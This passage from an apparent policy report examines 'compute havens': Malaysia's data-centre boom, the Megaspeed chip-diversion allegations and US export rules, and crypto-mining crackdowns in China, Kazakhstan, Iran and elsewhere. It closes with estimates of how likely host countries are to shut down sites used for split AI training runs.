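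Johor may be the clearest case of data-centre construction crossing a border because one government restricted it. It shows that a neighbour with land and power can take on a lot of displaced construction within a few years. But Singapore was refusing permission to build, which is a much bigger obstacle than having to report a training run. The move to Johor is therefore weak evidence about whether companies would relocate to avoid filing a report.

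### Approved projects and running capacity

The Malaysian government approved data-centre investments of 1.25 billion ringgit in 2021, or 0.4 per cent of all approved investment. In the first half of 2026 it approved 95.8 billion ringgit, or 43.9 per cent (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (Xinhua, 2026) puts the total from 2021 to mid-2026 at 385.7 billion ringgit, about $92 billion.

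Approvals had already slowed before the American rule. Mustaffa gives 123.5 billion ringgit for the first nine months of 2026, which leaves 27.7 billion for July to September, compared with an average of 47.9 billion in each of the two previous quarters. A single large campus can be worth billions, so one quarter isn't enough to establish a trend, but it would be a mistake to attribute every project that fails to appear next year to the rule.

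An approval is also only a permission to invest. Of 117 approved data-centre projects, 55 were operating in November 2026, as Tan reports. The various capacity figures differ even more:

| Measure | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Running capacity, November 2026 | About 1.4 |
| Peak demand from data centres, government projection for 2030 | 8.39 |
| Electricity supply approved for data centres by August 2026 | 12.3 |
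| Maximum demand of all 117 data centres, trade minister's figure | 23.5 |

The two middle figures come from The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). The largest figure exceeds the roughly 20 gigawatts that peninsular Malaysia used at its record peak in 2024, so nobody can expect all of it to be running soon. Running capacity is about 11 per cent of the approved electricity supply.

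Even the 1.4 gigawatts is a poor measure of AI computing power. Mustaffa's industry sources say Malaysian sites also run social media and online shops, which use many ordinary processors. Nobody has published a count of the accelerators in the country.

### What the government could see before November 2026

Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips or require data centres to disclose who uses them. Its main control is a permit, which the trade ministry began to require in July 2025, for exporting American AI chips or shipping them through the country. Exporters must also notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead. This followed pressure from Washington and a case in Singapore, where prosecutors had charged three men with fraud over servers that went to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

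An exit permit does not restrict remote access, because rented chips stay in the country. With an exit permit but no disclosure rule, the government could lawfully know very little about the largest group of foreign users.

Teoh reports an estimate by unnamed industry stakeholders that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, similarly links more than 45 per cent of capacity in both Malaysia and Thailand to China, but warns that no public data exist. For Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together, Garcia Herrero's estimate is 32 per cent counting only known Chinese owners and tenants, and 63 per cent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Given that wide range, the agreement on "about half" in Malaysia is only weak support for either figure. The two estimates also measure different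 things, because a Chinese-owned building can have American tenants.

The users are hard to identify partly because of how the industry is organised. By Garcia Herrero's count, companies built only 16 per cent of the region's data centres for their own use, compared with 48 per cent of live capacity in the United States. The rest is colocation, in which a landlord provides the building, power and cooling and tenants bring their own machines. The tenant may then rent those machines to someone else, so a government that asks the landlord will learn the tenant's name but may not learn which company is training a model.

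According to Teoh, Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and limits their Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer. Malaysia had not required anyone to provide this customer information, so Nvidia knows somewhat more than the government. The 49 per cent limit applies only to Nvidia's partners and still allows a very large amount of Chinese use.

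### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power for AI training. It was one of Nvidia's biggest customers, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, is a tenant in data centres in Malaysia.

American officials suspect that Megaspeed helped to move Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). That would be smuggling if the chips went without a licence. Separately, Tan cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. In that account, the chips stayed in Malaysia. The arrangement's legality would depend on who really owned and controlled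 them, since BIS had long said that renting out computing power was not an export.

The Johor allegation involves every layer of the colocation business, with YTL as landlord, Speedmatrix as tenant and Alibaba as the alleged user. Malaysian law did not require any of them to tell the government who the end user was.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Its chairman said in a statement that the company welcomed "appropriate government scrutiny" and operated within American law, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

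The three governments have said different things about the chips. American officials have been investigating since 2024, according to Faisal, and in November the Commerce and Justice departments announced that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. Singapore's authorities said on 12 November that they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 inquiry into Megaspeed and several other companies. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Singaporean and American investigations are continuing.

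Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 10 November that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal request from a foreign authority. Two days later he said that if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", which was a fair description of his powers. The following day his ministry added that visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine and had not cleared the company. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia, and promised to cooperate if asked.

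The American order that added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 24 November, Kuala Lumpur time, lists three of the seven under Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that only the first two were Malaysian. PT Megaspeed International is an Indonesian subsidiary, and according to the ministry, the company neither ran a data centre in Malaysia nor rented space in one. An operator relying only on the American list would therefore have been looking for a tenant that, by the ministry's account, had no presence in Malaysian data centres. The disagreement is minor, but it suggests that the two governments had not compared their records before the announcement.

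### Customs checks, an advisory and a proposed law

Johari raised the idea of a monitoring law on 12 November, before BIS published its rule. On 13 November his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether chips brought into Malaysia had been re-exported and, if so, whether this was lawful. Such a check can compare import declarations with export permits, but it can't find chips that smugglers took out under a false description unless someone also counts the machines that remain.

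Johari told operators to comply with the American rule and said on 18 November that the Malaysian government would notify all 117 approved projects once the US government had officially explained its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

Within a day of the companies being added to the US Entity List, the Malaysian agency that promotes and approves investment advised operators not to host or serve them. The advice is not binding, and the Entity List is not Malaysian law. But operators have a strong commercial reason to follow the advice, because they need US permission for their next shipment of accelerators.

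The proposed law would do more for oversight than either of these measures. According to AsiaOne, the government expects companies planning a data centre to disclose where it will be, who will operate it and how many graphics processors they will bring in. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* says that operators would also have to report power consumption, so that officials could check it against the declared chips. The article adds that chips vary in power draw and that the method could fail without physical audits.

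A rough calculation shows how large the error could be. A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws at most about 140 kilowatts, so 100 racks draw 14 megawatts at full load. At 71 per cent of full load, the meter would show an average of about 9.9 megawatts. If ten racks disappeared and the rest ran at the same load, it would show 8.9 megawatts. The reading would be about the same if all 100 racks were present and the average load fell to 64 per cent, perhaps because a customer finished a project early. Ten racks hold 720 accelerators worth about $50 million. A lower reading could prompt an inspection, but an inspector would have to count the racks on site to establish whether any were missing.

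Power data would be better for detecting a site that declares no accelerators. If an ordinary office server hall suddenly began using 10 megawatts day and night, inspectors would have reason to ask why. The law could also require operators to record the chips' serial numbers, so that inspectors could check a sample without needing to understand the customers' work.

### What a chip register would add to AI oversight

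The planned disclosures stop short of asking what tenants do with the chips. They would still let an AI regulator work out the largest training run that a site could host. Suppose an operator declares 5,000 GB300s, or about 12,500 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation they could perform

12,500 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

in 90 days. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below California's threshold for a frontier model. Three such sites could together exceed California's. If all three were in Malaysia, the register would give the government enough information to notice. If they were in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, the three governments would have to share their registers.

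The Megaspeed case is good evidence about chip diversion and remote access, but it gives little support to the claim that developers go abroad to avoid AI oversight. The alleged customer wanted chips that it couldn't buy at home. None of the allegations concerns a training run that someone should have reported under an AI law, and Malaysia had no such law. Chinese companies also release many of the models they train, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to keep them secret.

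The Malaysian government could have missed a large training run in the country's data centres. If half of the running capacity serves Chinese customers, that is about 700 megawatts. A tenth of that could power enough modern accelerators for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Under the rules in force, nobody had to tell the government the developer's name or the size of the run. Nobody has shown that such an unreported run took place, but the government would have had no routine way of finding out.

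### The effect on loans and share prices

Investors reacted before BIS published the rule. YTL Power, which holds the YTL group's data centres, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, between 10 and 13 November. An analyst told Teoh that shareholders were trying to work out how much of YTL Power's capacity Megaspeed rented, and whether YTL could enforce the contracts or find other tenants.

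Banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. One said that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". Foreign banks punish countries on the money-laundering grey list in a similar way. Doubt that the chips will arrive is enough to deter a lender, even without proof that the data centre broke the rules.

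Data centres in South-east Asia have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023. Garcia Herrero estimates that the region's banks provided 31 per cent of the total, European banks 19 per cent and Chinese banks 12 per cent. American pressure on data centres therefore also puts Malaysian and Singaporean banks at risk, and their governments are likely to listen to their complaints.

Investors have not pulled out altogether. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective", and that projects with many Chinese customers or no clear way to comply would struggle to get funding. A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project said that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-east Asia might never be built. Both speak from experience in the industry, but neither offers data. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on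 DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns.

A second American policy became a concern in December. President Trump had announced in November that he would restrict American companies from building data centres overseas, although the details and timing were still open. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian research house that Xinhua cites, estimates that large American cloud companies could move about 36 per cent of their overseas capacity home, and that this would affect about 10 per cent of Malaysia's pipeline. These estimates imply that these companies account for roughly 28 per cent of the pipeline. Kenanga thinks a complete withdrawal is unlikely, because some services have to be near their users and the United States is short of power too.

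The two policies have opposite effects on how easy it is to find out what runs in Johor. The November rule favours American companies, the operators over whom American authorities have the most power. If those companies then return to the United States, others might replace them, and it would be up to the Malaysian government to learn who they are.

### Local pressure over power and water

Johor residents' reasons for objecting to data centres have little to do with China. Mustaffa points to earlier reporting on pylons, noise and worries about property. Large sites need high-voltage lines, which run past people's homes, and their fans and generators can be loud. Many also use water for cooling, and Johor has had water shortages.

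The state and federal governments responded by setting conditions on building. In 2024 Johor set up a committee to vet applications, which rejected nearly 30 per cent of them within months. In November 2025 the state said it would stop approving the two lowest tiers of data centre, which by its account used far more water than the others. The federal government raised electricity charges for very large users in July 2025. Anwar has also said that data centres must meet strict environmental conditions.

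In October 2026 Johari told parliament that operators would have to pay for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use, as The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026) reports. The reason is that approved supply, at 12.3 gigawatts, is almost 4 gigawatts more than the government expects data centres to need in 2030, and power reserved for one company is hard to promise to another. Mustaffa's Shanghai source said that operators reserved a lot of power in advance, half of it for Chinese clients, because the likely profit could exceed any penalty. With those clients now in doubt, the new charge should make operators give up spare reservations sooner.

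These local measures affect how many data centres Malaysia gets and what they pay. They also give officials a reason to collect information on power use, which could help with other kinds of oversight. But years of complaints about water and pylons did not lead to a rule on who uses the chips.

American pressure did most to change policy on chips. The 2025 permit followed American demands, and the events of November 2026 are stronger evidence. On 10 and 12 November, Johari saw no grounds to investigate Speedmatrix, but by 24 November his ministry was preparing to tell every Malaysian data centre to shut it out. Between those dates, Washington had issued its rule and blacklisted the company. No public proof of diversion had appeared, and the American order itself cites only a risk.

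The United States may have had so much influence because Malaysia risked losing American investment and chips. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit across all industries, compared with around 38 billion each from China and Singapore. A host country with fewer American investors and fewer data centres waiting for chips might have responded more slowly. The monitoring law will be a better test of Malaysia's own commitment, since the government has yet to pass it and would have to pay for inspectors long after the scandal is over.

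### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Before the scandal, Singapore had already brought the 2025 fraud case and opened its own inquiry into Megaspeed. Its complaint about limited American help suggests that it wanted to defend that record. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said that Singapore is working with the United States on export enforcement. Singapore is nevertheless one of the five countries for which exporters now need a licence.

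Thailand and Indonesia have come up in the affair mainly because of companies based there. BIS listed Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary and its Indonesian one, which it placed under Malaysia. Garcia Herrero estimates that Thailand depends on Chinese business about as heavily as Malaysia does, which gives it a similar reason to worry about its data centres. The Malaysian government has had to explain itself more, probably because Malaysia has the larger data centre industry and the alleged Alibaba site.

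A developer would gain little by moving a project from Johor to one of these neighbours, since the new licence requirement covers them too. A Chinese customer would gain even less, because the control on remote access applies everywhere. Garcia Herrero notes that deals in Japan are already under review and that data centres used by ByteDance in Finland could also come under the rule. Two weeks after the rule took effect, reports from Malaysia described stalled loans and projects in doubt, but no confirmed move to a neighbouring country. Power is more likely to cause the next move. If Johor refuses more applications or charges more for electricity, companies may look to Thailand or to Indonesia's Batam island, as they once looked from Singapore to Johor.

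## Host-country crackdowns on crypto mining and what they imply for AI sites

Cryptocurrency miners set up where electricity is cheap, and disputes over electricity have driven them from country to country. Many countries that welcomed or tolerated them later banned them, cut off their power or taxed them heavily. This is the closest precedent for a host country turning against AI data centres, although AI sites earn far more from each unit of electricity and are much harder to move.

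### How a mining boom ends

Bitcoin miners run machines that make trillions of guesses a second at the answer to a puzzle, and whoever finds a valid answer first earns new coins. Since about 2013 they have mostly used chips that can only mine. The work needs little bandwidth and doesn't have to be near customers, so miners look mainly for cheap power. Their machines fit in cardboard boxes and can run in an old factory or a shipping container.

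In many host countries the government keeps electricity cheap, often to please households or revive industry. Miners arrive within months, much faster than anyone can build a power station, and use up the spare capacity. When blackouts follow, residents and manufacturers blame the miners, who employ few people and often send the coins abroad. The government then raises prices, cuts off the mines or bans them. Some miners ship their machines to another country, and others keep mining in secret.

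### China's ban and the hidden miners

A University of Cambridge estimate cited by Fortune (2021) put China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at 69.3 per cent in early 2020. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that this share was already falling when the crackdown came. The government began closing mines in May and June 2021, citing financial stability and energy use. China doesn't fit the usual sequence well, because its government acted mainly on national policy rather than in response to blackouts.

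Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the world's total mining power reached its low point on 27 June 2021 and had almost recovered by late December. The United States, a rich country with reliable courts, gained the most and became the leading host. Its share rose from 21.8 per cent in June to 37.8 per cent the following January, perhaps because of cheap power, available halls and favourable state laws. The researchers estimate these shares from location data that mining pools, groups of miners who share their rewards, collect from their members.

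China's reported share of world mining fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.3 per cent in September, too large a rise to have come from hidden capacity built in a month. The researchers think that many miners kept operating in China throughout, using foreign proxy servers to disguise their location until they felt safe using Chinese ones. The same data put Germany's share at 3 per cent, although the researchers knew of no significant mines there.

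Mining in China never ended. Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025) cites an estimate by the data firm CryptoQuant that China had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's mining capacity in late 2025. It attributes the comeback to cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in energy-rich provinces.

### Kazakhstan's boom and cut-off

Miners began moving to Kazakhstan in 2017, attracted by surplus coal power and empty Soviet-era buildings. Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023) describes how a state technology park, Astana Hub, offered tax breaks that covered data centres, without expecting miners to claim them. Roughly 100 mining-related companies registered and could import machines and transformers duty free. After China's crackdown, truckloads of equipment crossed the border, and by August 2021 Kazakhstan had 18.1 per cent of the world's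 mining power.

Kazakhstan's electricity use grew by 8 per cent between January and October 2021, four times the usual annual rate. Mining took more than 7 per cent of generating capacity, and the national utility had to buy power from Russia at inflated prices. Registered mines used over 600 megawatts. A minister later estimated that unregistered mines, often hidden inside other businesses, had used more than a gigawatt at their peak. President Tokayev complained in November that "we practically do not see financial returns" (Fortune, 2021). Foreign clients owned most of the machines in the registered mines and kept the coins.

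In October 2021 Kazakhstan's government said it would cut miners' electricity by 95 per cent, according to Fortune (2021). The announcement seems to have had little effect at first, since Kazakh mining power was only 9 per cent lower in January than in October in the Cambridge data. The government acted more forcefully after the mass protests of January 2022, in which more than 200 people died. The protests were about fuel prices, living standards and corruption, but power cuts had added to the anger. The grid operator cancelled all planned supplies to miners from 24 to 31 January, according to QazaqGreen (2022), and most miners never regained access.

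bne IntelliNews' *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city* notes that the authorities eventually cut off even mines run by relatives of people in power. Astana Hub expelled its mining companies and told some of them to pay tax on equipment they had imported duty free. A company that puts a data centre in a country for its incentives faces the same risk, since a government under pressure may withdraw them retroactively.

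Licensed firms moved about 30 per cent of their machines out of the country, the head of their trade association said in a report by QazMonitor. Some of the machines went to Russia, where customs officers seized many of them. Other miners left their machines to rust because the machines could do no other work.

Kazakhstan then taxed the remaining mining. *Kazakhstan's president signs law setting mining tax rates* (ForkLog) describes a tax of 1 to 10 tenge per kilowatt-hour, with the highest rates for miners who have the cheapest power. A miner who pays 8 tenge per kilowatt-hour for electricity owes another 10 in tax, which removes most of the reason to go there.

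The government has since changed course again. Valiyeva's *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners* reports that licensed miners produced about 3,400 bitcoins in 2024 but only 2,300 in 2025. Part of that fall came from the worldwide halving of the mining reward in April 2024. Since August 2026, miners who join a new scheme can buy electricity directly from power stations at regulated prices, in return for 10 per cent of the coins left after electricity costs. Orda.kz's *Electricity in Exchange for Crypto* says the scheme is meant for the largest companies and gives them long-term quotas. A host that has driven out an industry may therefore invite it back a few years later, once it has found a way to take a share of the income.

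### Iran, Kosovo and Kuwait

Iran legalised licensed mining in 2019, but by 2021 about 85 per cent of miners had no licence. Subsidised electricity made mining profitable almost anywhere, and some people hid machines in mosques. In May 2021, a day after the energy minister apologised for unplanned blackouts, President Rouhani banned all mining until 22 September (The New Arab, *Iran temporarily bans cryptocurrency mining after blackouts*). A second closure followed on 28 December (Tully, 2022, *Bitcoin mining is being banned in countries across the globe*). In June 2022, the government cut the power to all 118 licensed mining centres. Blockworks' *Iran Cracks Down on Crypto Miners as Electricity Demand Surges* says illegal miners might not have been affected. Registering made a mine easier for the government to switch off, which gave miners a reason not to register.

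Iran's share of world mining fell from 3.1 per cent in August 2021 to 0.1 per cent in January 2022, but these figures probably overstate the decline. The head of a licensed mining company told Naharnet (2024) that miners mask their location and spread their machines across several rented flats. The state electricity company was offering $725 for tips. *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) reports that officials were still offering rewards in June 2026. More than five years of temporary bans had not solved the problem, and on 2 December parliament amended the law to make mining without official permission illegal, according to *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (ПРАЙМ, 2026).

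A power station in Kosovo failed in December 2021, and the country had to import more than 40 per cent of its energy, according to TRT World's *Can a crypto-mining ban prevent an electricity crises in Kosovo?* (2022). The government declared a 60-day emergency and announced a ban on crypto mining on 4 January, bne IntelliNews reports. Many miners were in four majority-Serb northern municipalities where residents had paid nothing for electricity for years, at a cost of about 12 million euros a year.

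Police had seized nearly 430 mining devices by 12 January, RFE/RL reports. Even if each used about 3.3 kilowatts, as much as a machine in a Kazakh mine, together they would have drawn only 1.4 megawatts, too little to affect a national shortage much. One vehicle that police stopped was carrying 116 graphics cards, according to Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Intensifies Hunt for Banned Crypto-Mining Machinery* (2022). Unlike specialised mining chips, graphics cards can do other work, so owners who gave up mining could sell them.

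Kuwait had very cheap electricity and unclear rules on crypto mining before regulators banned the practice in 2023 (Blockworks, *‘Cheapest country to mine bitcoin’ just banned the practice altogether*). Serious enforcement began only in April 2025, when power was so short that the government told factories to stop work for six hours a day in summer (Singh and Hamill-Stewart, 2025, *Kuwait cuts off crypto mining to save power*). Officials raided homes in Al-Wafrah, in the far south. They had previously said that around 100 homes there were used for mining and that some consumed up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity.

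Electricity demand in the area fell by 55 per cent after the raids, according to The Star's *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025), while Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025) puts the fall at 60 per cent. If the raids caused the whole drop, even the lower figure would mean the miners had been using more power than everyone else in the area combined. Kuwait had only 0.05 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2022, so a tiny part of a global computing industry can overwhelm one district's power supply. The electricity ministry's figures do not show whether the miners stopped for good or moved to other homes.

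### Stolen electricity in Malaysia

Malaysia allows crypto mining if the miner pays for the electricity, but many miners steal it by bypassing the meter. The Star's *Electricity theft from illegal bitcoin mining costs TNB RM4.57bil in losses* (2025) reports that the national electricity company lost 4.57 billion ringgit to this theft between 2020 and August 2025. The company found theft at 13,827 premises, with an average loss of about 330,000 ringgit ($79,000) at each. It now keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants, according to Eng's *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*. DW reports that anti-corruption officials have joined police raids.

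Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 mining machines in 3,049 raids and arrested 629 people between 2022 and May 2026, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That averages about 25 machines per raid, so at 3.3 kilowatts per machine, a typical hidden mine draws roughly 80 kilowatts, less than a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Electricity thieves can leave cheap machines in an empty shop and accept losing some of them, but few people would take that risk with a $5 million rack.

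### Ethiopia, Norway and Russia

Some hosts have limited mining before power shortages became severe. Many Chinese miners moved to Ethiopia for its hydroelectric power, which cost them about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The state power company welcomed them at first because they paid in dollars. But nearly half of Ethiopians have no electricity, and in August 2025 the company said it had stopped issuing permits to new miners because it had no more power to allocate, though existing miners could stay.

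Norway's government announced in June 2025 that it would temporarily ban new data centres that mined with the most power-intensive methods. It wanted the electricity for other industries and said that mining created few jobs. Closing a mine can also cost its neighbours money. A crypto mine in the northern municipality of Hadsel shut in 2024 after long complaints about fan noise, and the local grid company raised household charges because it had lost a major customer.

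Russia legalised mining in November 2024 and banned it in some regions two months later. The full bans cover ten regions and last until March 2031, according to Москва 24's *Криптомайнинг в Московском регионе предложили запретить с 1 июля* (2026). The regions include Dagestan, Chechnya and the south of Irkutsk, a Siberian region with cheap hydroelectric power. In June 2026 the energy ministry proposed another ban, for Moscow, the surrounding region and parts of Kursk. It said mines were connecting to the grid where there was no year-round ban and could cause a power shortage, according to Российская газета's *Минэнерго предложило запретить майнинг цифровых валют в Москве и Курской области* (2026). Miners may have been moving there from the banned regions, though the ministry didn't say in its note where they came from. By August a six-year ban was going ahead, according to BFM.ru's *В Московском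 регионе и части Курской области запретят майнинг на шесть лет* (2026).

| Host | Main trigger | Time before the first major restriction | What happened to the mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Financial and energy policy | About 8 years | Much of it moved, some hid |
| Kazakhstan | Power shortage, then unrest | Over 4 years; about 8 months for arrivals from China | Most foreign miners left |
| Iran | Summer and winter shortages | Under 2 years from legalisation | Much of it hid |
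| Kosovo | Failed power station | About a year of fast growth | Police seized some; the rest is unclear |
| Kuwait | Summer shortage | Unclear; 2 years from ban to raids | Fell sharply in one area |
| Malaysia | Stolen power | No legal haven for theft | Continues in hiding |
| Ethiopia | No power left to allocate | About 3 years | Existing mines stayed |
| Norway | Power wanted for other uses | Many years | Planned ban covered new sites only |
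| Russia | Regional shortages | 2 months from legalisation | Banned by region |

These periods are approximate, because few booms have a clear starting date. Several hosts gave miners between one and four years before cracking down. That would be long enough for a developer to complete many 90-day training runs, but too short for an investor who needs more than four years to recover the cost of the chips. A government that wants early warning of a short-lived compute haven therefore can't count on the host to close it in time.

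### Money, machines and buildings

AI data centres can pay much more for electricity than miners. In late 2025 a miner with efficient machines earned about $40 a day from equipment drawing 17.5 kilowatts, or roughly $95 per megawatt-hour. By the estimates used for the country ranking, one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin accelerators costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, and draws about 4.2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. Its owner must earn around $860 per megawatt-hour to cover costs.

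| | Bitcoin mine | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per MWh | About $95 in late 2025 | At least $860 to break even |
| Computing hardware per megawatt | About $1 million | About $34 million |
| Cooling | Fans in a hall | Liquid cooling for the newest racks |
| Other uses for the chips | None for specialised chips | Most kinds of AI work |

Kazakhstan's highest tax rate, 10 tenge per kilowatt-hour, is about $20 per megawatt-hour. It would take a fifth of a miner's revenue but add only about 2 per cent to the cost of an AI site. Higher tariffs could therefore drive miners away with little effect on an AI developer, so a host that wanted the developer to leave would have to cut off the power or ban the work. The higher revenue from AI also attracts miners. CryptoRank cites a forecast by the investment firm VanEck that the 12 largest listed mining companies could earn almost $14 billion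 more a year by switching a fifth of their work to AI. VanEck sells crypto investments, so its forecast may be optimistic, but American miners such as CleanSpark and MARA are already converting their sites.

In those conversions, the valuable asset is the grid connection. The old machines are no use for AI, and a mining hall usually needs new cooling, backup power and faster network links. The building, power equipment and cooling for an AI data centre typically cost around $10 million per megawatt, excluding chips, and the owner can't move them elsewhere. A crackdown on mining can free substations for AI that nobody would have built without mining.

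Accelerators have a much better resale market than mining machines. If a host country closed an AI site, the owner could sell the chips or perhaps move them, provided export controls allowed it. Besides the transport and customs cooperation that miners needed to leave Kazakhstan, the owner of 10,000 advanced accelerators might need permission from the US government. This added obstacle makes the owner more likely to stay and negotiate, which gives the host government more power to demand information.

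Crypto mines provide few permanent jobs. The Kazakh company BTC.kz employed 70 people around the time one of its mines was drawing 35 megawatts. A large AI data centre also needs relatively few people once construction ends, so residents may ask what they get in return.

Governments support AI much more strongly than they supported mining. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh have tied state-owned companies and foreign policy to it, and would probably ration other users' electricity first. Kazakhstan is planning an AI site, but its treatment of miners suggests that official support can disappear quickly when voters or protesters blame an industry for cold homes.

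Kazakhstan's mines used more than 1.6 gigawatts at their peak, whereas each of four sites in a split run of 10^26 FLOP would need 8 to 13 megawatts before cooling. One such site could strain a small town's power line but not a national grid. A whole AI industry could set off the sequence that ended the mining booms, but a single developer with small sites in several countries probably would not, and its neighbours might never have reason to complain.

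### Opposition to AI data centres

Public opposition to AI data centres usually takes effect before construction. A large data centre needs land, water and planning permission, and each application gives opponents a chance to stop it. Crypto miners could fill an existing hall in weeks, so residents often discovered them only when the noise or blackouts began.

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the land for a large data-centre complex called Project Blue. Residents had objected to how much water and electricity it would use in a desert. The opposition led the developer to switch to a design that needed much less water, but the project continued on the same site, which was on county land.

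In Indianapolis the following month, Google withdrew its request to rezone more than 450 acres of mostly farmland shortly before the council was due to vote on it. Neighbours had worried about water, power bills and the loss of farmland. Google gave up the site but kept building data centres elsewhere, including in Indiana.

Residents of Cerrillos, in Santiago, Chile, had long objected to the water that a planned $200 million Google data centre would use. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the project's permit and required officials to consider how climate change would affect the local aquifer. That September, Google said it would restart the application with air cooling. The project was a general cloud data centre, but an AI site would face the same objection.

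None of these decisions closed a running data centre. Singapore's 2019 pause also left existing sites alone, and the protests in Johor led mainly to conditions on new ones. Once open, an AI site therefore seems much safer from local opposition than a crypto mine was. However, the cases in Tucson, Indianapolis and Santiago were chosen because opponents had some success, so they can't show how often opponents succeed. Residents there can also use courts or councils. In a country where people can't object to a permit, anger may build until the government reacts as suddenly as Kazakhstan's did.

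### The chance of losing a host

A developer could spread its sites over several countries to reduce the damage from any one closure. Suppose each host has the same chance q of closing its site within a year and the hosts decide independently. The chance that none of n hosts closes its site is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 10 per cent and three hosts, this is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The table also shows a lower and a higher value of q. All three values are illustrative, because the list of mining cases contains only countries that took action and so can't provide a good estimate of q.

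| Hosts | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 20% | Computing power lost with each site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% | All |
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 49% | One third |
| 6 | 26% | 47% | 74% | One sixth |

Using more hosts makes an interruption more likely but each interruption less serious. If each host has a probability q of closing within a year, the average share of computing power lost in a year is q, however many hosts there are. But more hosts reduce the developer's risk of losing everything. With six independent hosts and q at 10 per cent, the chance that all six close within a year is one in a million.

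A training run is also shorter than a year, so the chance of a closure during it is lower than the annual figure. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of at least one closure during a 90-day run is 1 − (1 − q)^(90n/365), where q is the annual chance of closure in each host country and n is the number of hosts. If q is 10 per cent, the chance is 2.6 per cent with one host, 7.5 per cent with three and 14 per cent with six. If one of six equal sites closed halfway through, a run using low-communication training could continue, but the remaining 45 days of work would take 54. With three sites, it would take about 68. With only one, the developer would have to find another data centre before resuming the run from a saved copy.

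It is doubtful that shutdowns in different countries are independent, even without foreign pressure. Within four weeks in the winter of 2021–22, Iran shut down crypto mining for the second time, Kosovo banned it and Kazakhstan cut off miners' power. Cold weather had raised demand in all three countries, and Kazakhstan had also taken in many of the miners that China had expelled. A miner with a third of its machines in each country could have lost the use of all of them in less than a month. Hosts that rely on hydroelectric power could also face the same drought.

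The hosts' risks are no longer independent if foreign governments press them jointly. If, on top of the separate 10 per cent risks, there is a 5 per cent chance each year that outside governments persuade all six hosts to close their sites together, the chance of losing every site rises from one in a million to slightly more than 5 per cent. Adding a seventh host that would yield to the same pressure hardly reduces it. The American rule of November 2026 closed no sites, but it restricted new chips for five countries on the same day, including three of the four hosts in the Thai company's plan.

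## International measures that could close compute havens

A compute haven works only as long as chip suppliers, cloud companies and other governments cooperate, and each proposal for closing havens targets at least one of them. Cloud companies could identify their large customers, suppliers could track chips after a sale or sell only to countries with adequate oversight, and governments could limit training runs by treaty. Split runs complicate all of these proposals because each run's records are spread across several countries, and each record by itself looks like a smaller project.

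### Identifying cloud customers

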